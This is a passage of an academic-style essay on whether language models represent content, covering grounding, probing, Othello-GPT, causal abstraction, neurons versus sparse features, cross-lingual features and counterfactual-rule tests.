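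The comparison with uranium is partly fair, but a reader who learns about uranium from books already knows some things first-hand, such as what metal looks like and what it is like to be ill. A model trained on text has learned everything from testimony, which Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge is a substantial difference. Whether it defeats the comparison depends on whether a chain of testimony can carry content to a system that has no other source of it. We can't settle this with the uranium example, because every reader in it also has first-hand experience.

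Inherited reference also explains the content of what a model writes better than the content of its internal states. When a tape recorder plays back the word "Paris", the word refers to the city, but no one would say that the magnetised patches on the tape represent the city for the tape recorder. To represent Paris, a direction in the model's activations needs a function in the model's own processing as well as a link to the city, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière require both. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that reference is the relation that matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) tries to connect reference with conceptual role by arguing that people's habits of referring to things leave traces in how words relate to one another, which training turns into stable numerical relations.

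Training on pictures only partly settles what a direction represents. Suppose that a model also learns from captioned photographs, and that its Paris direction responds to a wordless picture of the Eiffel Tower. Then the direction can't represent only a pattern of words, but it might represent a pattern of words or pixels. A photograph of the Texan replica also raises the earlier question again. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained on recordings of human sensations and movements. It would have much richer information than text provides, but it would still be learning from records of people's interactions with the world. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. For instance, attaching a trained language model to a robot doesn't by itself give the model's states new functions.

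On their account, training would make a difference if success in it depended on what happens in the world. In a blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) give the example of Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images and language with records of actions. Some of its states persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about the right result. Tools could matter in the same way. If developers trained a travel agent program on whether its customers arrived in the right Paris, a state that confused Paris, France, with Paris, Texas, would lead to failures that plausible text could not hide. Giving a finished model a booking tool would not have this effect unless further training followed. It would also make it unclear whether the content belonged to the language model or to the whole system of model, memory and tools.

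The contents of a network's representations may not match human concepts at all. The direction that researchers label "Paris" might track a property that helps predict text but has no name in English, such as being a place that novelists describe to readers who have never been there. The direction would then be active for Paris most of the time, but often for Venice too.

### From Paris to "Paris is in France"

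Even a direction that represents the city does not represent any claim about it. Chalmers (2025) therefore argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding a system's active concepts is not enough to understand the system. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

Directions in activation space for Paris, France and being inside something could all be active when a model processes "Paris is in France", "Paris is not in France" or "France is in Paris". To represent the true sentence, the model also needs to mark which place contains the other and whether the sentence affirms or denies this. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same problem when they asked how a network could tell "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John".

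Chalmers adds that a system can take different attitudes to the same proposition. A person can believe it, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. A model writing a novel in which Paris belongs to Germany has to use "Paris is in Germany" to continue the story, and still answer "France" when asked where Paris really is. Researchers who found a state representing the proposition would need to find out which attitude it reflected. They would also need to know whether they were looking for something stored or something active. Chalmers suggests that a network would hold standing beliefs in its weights and its current judgements in its activations.

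Chalmers counts map-like states as well as sentence-like ones, because both can be right or wrong about the world. A paper map represents that Paris is in France by placing the dot for Paris inside the outline of France, although no part of the map means "is in". A network could do something similar if its activations for French cities all fell within one region. Williams's conditions would then apply to the region, so later processing would have to depend on whether a city's activation fell inside it. Williams notes that researchers have yet to establish whether models are sensitive to relations of this kind.

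A fact that never changes also poses a problem for measuring content by information. Paris is in France in every text that is accurate on the point, so there is no uncertainty for a state to reduce, and strictly speaking no state carries information about whether Paris is in France. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing whether a model's states vary with the country across many cities. They could also train a second network on text in which Paris has always been in Belgium, and look for the state that differs between the two networks.

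## How can we tell that a network uses a feature?

Suppose researchers compare a network that learned that Paris is in France with one that learned that it is in Belgium, and find an activation pattern that differs between the two. The pattern might cause one network to answer "France" and the other "Belgium", or it might be a by-product of training that no later layer responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that an observer can decode a property from the network's activations. A stronger claim is that the network uses this information. The strongest is that a feature has a specific computational role, such as holding a subtotal for a later step to add to.

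### Reading a property off the activations

Researchers usually test the weakest claim with a probe, which is a classifier trained on a network's activations. To find out whether the activations mark the tense of a verb, for example, they run the network on thousands of sentences whose tense they already know and record the activations at one layer. Without changing the network's weights, they train the probe to tell past from present using only those activations, then test it on sentences it hasn't seen. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and answers "past" if the total is positive and "present" if it isn't. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers find many of the directions they discuss this way.

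A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain certain information, but the network may not use it. In a 2021 study, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and arranged the training so that certain grammatical properties could not help with the answer. Probes could still detect those properties in the activations. Hu and colleagues also cite a study by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, in which a probe's accuracy for a property did not reliably indicate how much the network's behaviour depended on that property.

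We should expect a language model to contain information it doesn't use, because it receives the whole sentence as input. Unless training leads the model to discard the sentence's tense, some trace of it will probably survive in the later layers.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well a classifier can predict the property from surface facts about the input, such as which short runs of letters it contains. The ceiling is how well anything could predict the property from the whole input. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap that it covers:

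(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The probes that Gurnee and Tegmark used to read the locations of places from Llama 2 do fairly well by this measure. Worldwide, the spelling of a place's name accounts for 61% of the variation in coordinates, presumably because names that look alike often come from the same region, and the probes accounted for 63–77% of the remaining variation. They did much worse within New York City, where spelling accounted for about 33% of the variation. The probes accounted for 22% with a small version of Llama 2 and 36% with a large one, and the large model's advantage over spelling is within the margin of error. These probes therefore give no evidence that the model has a map of the city rather than a memory for borough names and street numbers.

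Another set of probes predicted a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social class from the chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier given only the words of the conversations scored 92–98%, because the test conversations contained deliberate clues. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the chatbot represents its users' ages, though it may.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt to show that a network uses a feature that can be decoded from it involves the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player then flips the trapped discs. A disc can change colour many times, but a written record of the game lists only where players put their discs, so anyone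 who wants to know the current position has to work out every flip.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model to predict the next move in such records. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can move to (the other four are full from the start). Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another copy, trained without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

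Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always predicting "empty" gives an error rate of 47%. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than their rate of roughly 27% on an untrained network. With a small neural network as the probe, the error rate fell to 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% for the untrained network. They concluded that the model represents the board, though in a form that no linear probe can decode.

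The untrained network clearly contains information it doesn't use. Probes could get almost three-quarters of the squares right from its activations, yet nearly every move it predicted was illegal. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions a different worry about the nonlinear probe's success. The probe is itself a neural network, so it might have worked out the board on its own. Its failure on the untrained network is some evidence against this, because a probe that could work out the board alone should have done better there.

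To find out whether the model uses the board, Li and colleagues edited it. They took a position in which the probe read a square as white, for example, and changed the activations until it read that square as black and all the others as before. The method resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the activations *x* change:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board, and α sets the size of each step. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from a chosen layer onwards, because later layers also used unedited activations for earlier moves and partly restored the original board.

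After the edits, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board instead of the real one. In half of the tests, no sequence of legal moves could have produced the edited board, so the model can't have been recalling a similar position from training.

When researchers edited an Othello model's activations to flip one disc in its representation of the board, the model predicted the moves that the flip had made legal and dropped those it had made illegal. This is good evidence that the model uses the representation, because edits that merely damaged the model would have led to more illegal predictions in no particular pattern. To foresee these changes, an observer would have to know which square the altered activations represented and how to play Othello. Yetman recommends tests of this kind, in which researchers alter a state and see whether behaviour changes in a way that fits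 the state's supposed content.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg revised the account in 2023. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and these probes could read the board almost perfectly. Suppose a direction has the value +1 when a square holds the mover's disc and −1 when it holds the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. Over a whole game, black and white discs both average about zero on this direction, so a linear probe cannot read colour from it. A nonlinear probe can, by combining the direction with information about whose turn it is.

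Ownership is also more convenient for the model to represent than color, because the model has to predict moves for both players. A single set of rules about "mine" and "yours" covers them both, whereas rules about black and white would need two versions. Nanda and his colleagues could edit the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, so it is hard to maintain that the probe had computed the board state itself. The earlier probes had located a real representational vehicle, but its discoverers got the content slightly wrong.

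Garg's comparison supports the revision. A baseline classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips predicts the colour of 80% of squares correctly. Garg reports 74% for the linear colour probe, so its share of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy is (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30, and it gives no evidence that the model tracks flips. The linear ownership probe gets 99%, against a baseline of 81%.

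Other recent work has mostly extended these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and again finds evidence that the models represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that researchers have found a linear representation of the board even in models with one layer and one attention head, and a stronger one in deeper models. The original model also represents which discs each move flips.

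*MetaOthello* (2026) describes models trained on more than one version of Othello, with separate probes for the board in each version. For one pair of versions, the two sets of probes found only moderately similar directions. But adding a direction from the standard game altered the board in the other version almost as reliably as adding that version's own direction. So an intervention along a direction can work even if the model's own processing relies on a somewhat different one. The interventions also acted on every layer at once, which gives the strongest effect but may change more than the experimenters want.

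None of these experiments establishes how the model computes which pieces flip. It might apply one procedure to every line on the board, or have learned thousands of separate rules about local patterns of moves.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can learn about a feature's role by writing down an algorithm that the network might be following and testing whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's steps. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed this approach, which they call causal abstraction. Suppose a researcher suspects that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing the subtotal in a certain group of units, and then adding the third. The network's answers can't confirm this, because adding the numbers in any order gives the same total.

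The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), for which the units should hold 3, and then on (4, 5, 6), for which they should hold 9. The next step is to run (1, 2, 3) again, but this time to replace the activations of those units with the ones recorded from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network will add 9 to 3 and output 12. In general, for a first input *b* and a second input *s*, the prediction is

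output = (s₁ + s₂) + b₃

If the units held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they held the final total, it would be 15, and if they did nothing, it would still be 6. An output of 12 rules out these possibilities, but the units could still hold the sum of the *last* two numbers. They would then carry 11 over from the second run, and the network would add 1 to get 12. Because (4, 5, 6) is (1, 2, 3) with 3 added to each number, the output is 12 whichever two numbers the units add. Using (4, 7, 9) instead would separate the possibilities, because the output would be 14 if the units held the sum of the first two numbers, 17 for the last two, and 15 for the first and third. Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches the prediction.

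In a real network, the subtotal is unlikely to sit in a convenient group of units. It may be spread over a whole layer and mixed with other information, in which case the researcher needs a mapping from the layer's activations to the steps of the algorithm. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if this mapping can be any function, the test is worthless, because under fairly mild assumptions any network then fits any algorithm. Roughly, the activations in a layer differ for every input, so a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do next, and produce replacement activations that lead the network to the required output.

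They also demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Tom". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough mapping, every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted.

The usual safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, which are too simple to do the computation themselves. This restriction makes sense only if networks store information linearly. Othello-GPT seems to, but *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives reasons for caution. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. If a direction stood for one concept, and the distance along it for how much of that concept was present, increasing the strength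 should have produced more of the same effect. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer the model towards a different task but together steer it towards an unrelated third. Hewitt searched for these cases deliberately, so they show that a model can respond to directions in this way, but not that it usually does.

### Rival explanations and hidden repairs

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that a network has to fit an algorithm to be following it, but that fitting it is not enough. They cite a result by Maxime Méloux and colleagues about circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. An algorithm may match several circuits in the same network, and a circuit may match several algorithms, so a researcher who stops at the first good match may miss the others.

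Sun and Toneva's own experiments suggest that comparing networks with one another can narrow the choice. They built networks to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from one to ten exactly once. They made 100 networks for each of six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. All 600 were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished the algorithms. Sun and Toneva then used the networks' activations to measure how hard it was to tell two algorithms apart, from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible). Pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting algorithm and a counting algorithm scored 0.01. The method can therefore show that two networks work differently, but it doesn't show how either of them works.

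Interventions can also mislead because a network adjusts to them. A common way to test part of a network is ablation, which means setting its activation to zero or a neutral value and seeing what gets worse. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found that when they ablated attention heads in language models, later parts of the network partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied with the input. A small effect may therefore mean either that the ablated part does very little or that other parts compensate for its loss.

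Effects can also be misleadingly large. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly as soon as an experimenter silences a certain brain region, but recover their song after a while if the region is permanently damaged. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the region, so the immediate loss of song exaggerates the region's own contribution. An abrupt ablation in a network may similarly disrupt later layers by giving them activations unlike any that occurred in training.

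Neuroscientists can test for backups. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts which movement it will make. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side can evidently restore the other's activity, which no experiment on one side alone would have revealed. Researchers who suspect that one attention head is covering for another can likewise ablate the two separately and then together.

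### Neurons or learned features?

Before running these tests, researchers have to decide which parts of the network to examine. Most layers of a language model contain attention heads and a block of ordinary units, which are called "neurons" in this debate. Each neuron contributes to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that later layers take as input.

Neurons look like the natural place to start, but by 2023 many researchers had given up on them. Anthropic (2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated things. One in an image classifier, for example, responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several concepts into the same neurons. To unpack them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which learns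 to rebuild the first network's activations *x* from a long list of directions *d*:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The autoencoder usually has many more directions than *x* has numbers, but training penalises it for using many at once, so almost all the amounts *f* are zero for any one input. The learned features are often easier to label than neurons. For instance, one might be active only for text in Arabic.

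Hu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained separately on the same activations can find different individual features, although as a group the features cover much the same space. Someone who intervenes on a learned feature may therefore be testing something that another training run would not have produced.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers were wrong to abandon neurons. Cammarata had helped discover the circuit that led to the idea of superposition. In that circuit, an image classifier seemed to store information about cars in a set of neurons for dogs. This information would have been useful only if later neurons recovered it, and Cammarata now says that none do. If so, researchers could decode the information but mistakenly concluded that the network used it.

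Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures make sense once we know their history. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. This is a weakness, because someone who knows the neuron's history may be tempted to count "iy" and "do it yourself" as one job, while someone who saw only the finished neuron could fairly count two.

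*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published the following month, looks at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for text about both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

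Some of this consistency comes from the network's design. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so only the size and sign of its contribution can change. This list rarely combines two unrelated concepts, although superposition would have led us to expect that it often would.

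Other results favour neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers can describe a model's processing with about as few neurons as learned features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

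A small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to this work, counted the neurons that 23 models needed for each token, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error in each model. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear function, no one could follow what they were all doing together.

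Some researchers still accept superposition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) treat neurons as mixtures that researchers need to separate. They add that even a perfect list of features would leave some connections between features that do nothing useful and make the network harder to read. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) suggests that both sides may be partly right, because the residual stream, unlike the neurons, has to carry far more than it has room for.

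The recent evidence makes neurons a reasonable place to start. They are parts of the network itself, so an experimenter can ablate one without first training a second network or choosing a mapping. But a single neuron will seldom represent a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons were related to the fact. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis and checking it against the alternatives.

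A neuron with one clear job may also represent something other than what its label suggests. The neuron that adds "John" does so whether the name belongs to a piece of software or an evangelist, so it seems to represent the name rather than a person. To find a state that represents the person, researchers would have to change the name while keeping the person the same, for example by switching to Spanish, in which the evangelist is called Juan.

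## Does behaviour follow meaning when the form changes?

If "John" and "Juan" name the same person, a network whose behaviour depends on the person should respond to both names in the same way. In Pylyshyn's test for minds, the experimenter instead changes what people believe and sees whether their behaviour changes in a way that makes sense. A language model needs both tests because everything it writes depends on its context, and changes to that context that have no bearing on a question can still alter the answer.

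For example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave reasoning models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Four small DeepSeek models answered the second problem correctly in 36.2% of cases on average when the prompt left out the first problem, and in 57.2% when it included an answer to the first. The second problem was the same in both prompts, and the answer to the first was irrelevant to it. The prompts also had different instructions, so the extra answer may not have caused the improvement.

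A change in behaviour is evidence of content sensitivity only if an experimenter could have predicted it from the content. The change should also occur when the new content is expressed in other words or another language, and it should not occur when the wording changes about as much but the relevant content stays the same.

Pylyshyn's sentences about John, Fred and the book show how such a test might go. In "John gave the book to Fred because he finished reading it", "he" refers to John, but if "finished reading it" is changed to "wanted to read it", "he" refers to Fred. Anyone who knows what books are for can predict both readings. A researcher could ask a model who "he" is in the first sentence, then reword the sentence as "John handed Fred the novel because he had got to the end of it", or translate it into French, where "il" is just as ambiguous. If the model's behaviour follows the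 meaning, its answer should still be John.

The researcher could then add Pylyshyn's background, in which the book is Fred's reward for finishing it, and "he" should become Fred. If the reward is a *bicycle* instead, the background has almost the same words, but it no longer explains why John would hand over the book, so "he" should be John again. A model that had only learned to associate rewards with the person who receives them would answer "Fred" both times. (Pylyshyn published his sentences in the 1990s and a model may have seen them in training, so a real test would need new ones.)

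### When content and word statistics disagree

Even when a sentence is new, a model might choose "John" because of which words tend to occur together, since people often write about finishing a book and passing it on. In most text, the answer that fits the content also fits the statistics. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, therefore looks to cases where one answer fits the content and another fits the statistics.

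Wu distinguishes statistical encodings from what she calls content-manipulable representations. A statistical encoding compresses patterns in the training data, and the system uses it according to where it falls among those patterns. How the system uses a content-manipulable representation depends instead on what the representation is about. Such a representation can also be wrong, and the error must count as a failure within the system itself, not only to an observer. On her account, a state of either kind can be fairly simple or very elaborate.

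Wu expects the operations of a system with content-manipulable representations to track content even where content and text statistics disagree. One example is the old riddle about whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a kilogram of steel. Writers nearly always follow it with "they weigh the same". If someone changes the riddle to *two* kilograms of feathers, the text statistics still favour that answer, even though the feathers now weigh more.

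Wu thinks the evidence is unfavourable to language models. She cites two studies from 2024. Wan and colleagues found that models were sensitive to wording and order in ways that matched text statistics better than logic. Zhou and colleagues found that models did worse when a problem kept its logical structure but lost its usual common-sense associations. An early study of GPT-4 seemed to her to fit the same pattern, with strong results where familiar regularities pointed to the right answer and fragile ones elsewhere. She does not claim to have proved that models lack representations. She treats her requirement as a diagnostic expectation, which a system with representations might occasionally fail to meet.

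These studies are from 2023 and 2024, but the inference has a more lasting problem. A model that does worse when statistics and content disagree could be using only statistics, or it could be using both. To tell which, we need to know whether a system that used only statistics could have got as many answers right as the model did.

Wu also cites Judea Pearl's work on causation, which shows that observed correlations alone do not settle what causes what. She concludes that training on text could not, even in principle, produce states that track causes. This conclusion seems hasty, because text includes recipes, repair manuals and reports of experiments, which describe what happens when somebody intervenes. A model trained on such text learns from more than passive observation, even though it did not intervene itself.

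### Concepts shared across languages

The best evidence that behaviour can follow content when the form changes comes from studying a model's internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's neurons. They used it to trace which features influenced one another on a given prompt, then checked the tracing by changing those features in the original model.

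Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It might have memorised this, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features for Texas and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". In another test, suppressing the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas but had little effect on those for naming a capital. Hu and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence when they advise researchers to predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

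Lindsey and colleagues also found signs that the model used a shortcut to the answer alongside the step through Texas. When they replaced Texas with a place that was not an American state, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly. The model's slot for "the state in question" apparently accepts some contents more readily than others, much as Millière would expect.

They then asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three prompts led to similar processing, with features for smallness, for opposites and for the language of the prompt. Of the 27 features that they labelled multilingual, 20 were active in all three cases. They could also change each ingredient separately:

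- When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. In English, according to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, it wrote "little".
- When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- When they replaced the features for the prompt's language with those for another, it gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

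The replacement features for synonyms and for heat came from English prompts but had the predicted effect in French and Chinese. An account of the model based only on English words could not explain this.

The form changes even more in an example from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active when the model was about to write the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although nothing in the citation looks like a sum. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which for volume 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that both end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. If the model had simply memorised the year, there would be no reason for the swap to produce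 one ending in 8.

To find out how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active for a range of paragraphs and for their translations. They measured the overlap as

overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in either)

If two texts each activate 40 features and share 30, then 50 features are active in at least one text, and the overlap is 30/50 = 0.6. In the model's middle layers, translations overlapped far more than unrelated paragraphs. The first and last layers were much more specific to one language, as expected of layers that process and produce particular words. Haiku also had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet.

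These results call for caution. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt before they changed the output, so the intervention pushed the model well outside its normal range. The features for largeness also had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones, which suggests that English is something like a default. Finally, Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from their successes, and they say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

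These results show that behaviour can stay the same across large changes of form, but they mostly don't meet Wu's requirement. "Small" and "petit" have similar relations to other words in their own languages, and translated texts connect the two directly, so a state that tracked text statistics could also be shared by both. Writers also often mention California and Sacramento together. To meet the requirement, a model has to give an answer that its training text makes improbable.

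### Altered rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task can make the right answer improbable. For example, 2 + 3 × 4 is normally 14, because multiplication comes first. If the prompt states that addition comes first, the answer is 20. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) describes 472 competition problems that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote in this way. *MatheMagic* (2025) uses nine kinds of change, such as swapping the plus and times signs, reversing the digits of numbers and changing the number base. A program generates its problems at the time of the test, so models cannot have memorised the answers.

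Changing the number base is a neat test because the procedure stays almost the same, and an observer can often tell from the answer which rule the model followed. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 46 and 37, we first add 6 and 7, which makes thirteen, or one nine and four left over. We write 4 and carry 1, then add 4, 3 and 1 to get 8, so the answer is 84. Adding in base ten would give 83.

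*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced tests of this kind for language models, including sums in base nine. According to *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), it compared GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks. The models did substantially worse on the altered versions, whether or not they were prompted to reason step by step, but in most cases still did better than chance. They were also given comprehension checks, such as finding the number after 38 in base nine (40). GPT-4 usually did well on these, so misunderstanding the new rule cannot explain most of its errors.

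More recent results show a similar drop. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model with seven billion weights solved 74.80% of ordinary problems but only 41.20% of problems with contrary-to-fact rules. A model with three billion fell from 64.20% to 36.00%. The paper concludes that models "consistently default to reciting memorized knowledge". "Consistently" is too strong, because both models solved altered problems at more than half the rate of ordinary ones, and a memorized answer would have been wrong wherever the new rule changed the answer. The scores better support the conclusion that the stated rule influenced the models' answers but often failed to override memorized knowledge. Both models are small, so the scores are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

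### Orbits without forces

A network can also face a new task that depends on the same facts as its old one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose the motion of planets because of its history. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the planet and the sun, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and the distance *r* between them:

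F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here *G* is a constant. Newton's law also covers things that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet.

Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions almost perfectly in systems it had never seen (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, but its predictions for the other points were poor.

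A larger version of the experiment used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that the network's predictions followed. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different laws, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. The task was feasible, because the same program found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

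The network therefore predicted orbits very well but did not apply Newtonian mechanics to the new task. It may still have represented something about the orbits, perhaps as Kepler did, which would not necessarily make Newton's law easy to learn. The experiment measures what a network readily learns from a few examples, so a network could fail it despite having a representation that fine-tuning did not use.

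Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello, the game in which earlier experimenters had changed a network's moves by editing its representation of the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, a bit like paraphrases. The researchers gave each position a random label, fine-tuned each network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave matching answers for sequences that led to the same position. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a network with the same general design as a language model scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network that had not been trained on Othello moves. The Othello-trained network also tended to confuse positions that had the same legal moves, which its original training had hardly required it to distinguish.

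On other new tasks, the training clearly helped. After being fine-tuned to say which colour had more discs, the network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the network without that training. So it had learned something about the board that it could use for more than choosing moves, but it did not base its answers on the position in every task. This is unsurprising on Harding's account, which makes representation relative to a task, but it is more of a problem for Yetman, who wants a representation to help explain a broad range of related behaviour.

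In a smaller test, Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of those times, then asked for the force at the others. The models' training data certainly covered Newton's law, but most of their predictions were poor. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to infer that the law was relevant. That takes a different ability from knowing the law, and physics students often know a law but fail to recognise an unlabelled case of it.

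Some of the original network's trouble came from its design. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. Before training, the tokens for two neighbouring places were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the network never learned a precise map. Without accurate positions, it could not compute distances or the forces that depend on them. The researchers trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding random noise so that small errors would not build up.

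The networks' representations depended on how many earlier positions they received. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the results reversed, at about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. This makes sense because, over a short interval, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from its last two, whereas fitting an ellipse takes more points. Context length, which is part of the network's architecture on any account, thus helped determine whether its states resembled Kepler's theory or Newton's. These probe results don't show whether the network with two positions would use the force in a new task.

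### Errors that people make too

"All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are flowers." Many people accept this argument, although the conclusion does not follow. The mistake is easier to see in an argument of the same form about cats, because nobody believes that cats are flowers. Millière cites work by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues, who found such content effects in language models as well as in people. The effects occur in judgements of whether arguments are valid and in the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The task is much easier when the rule is about something familiar, such as the legal drinking age, than when it is about letters and numbers.

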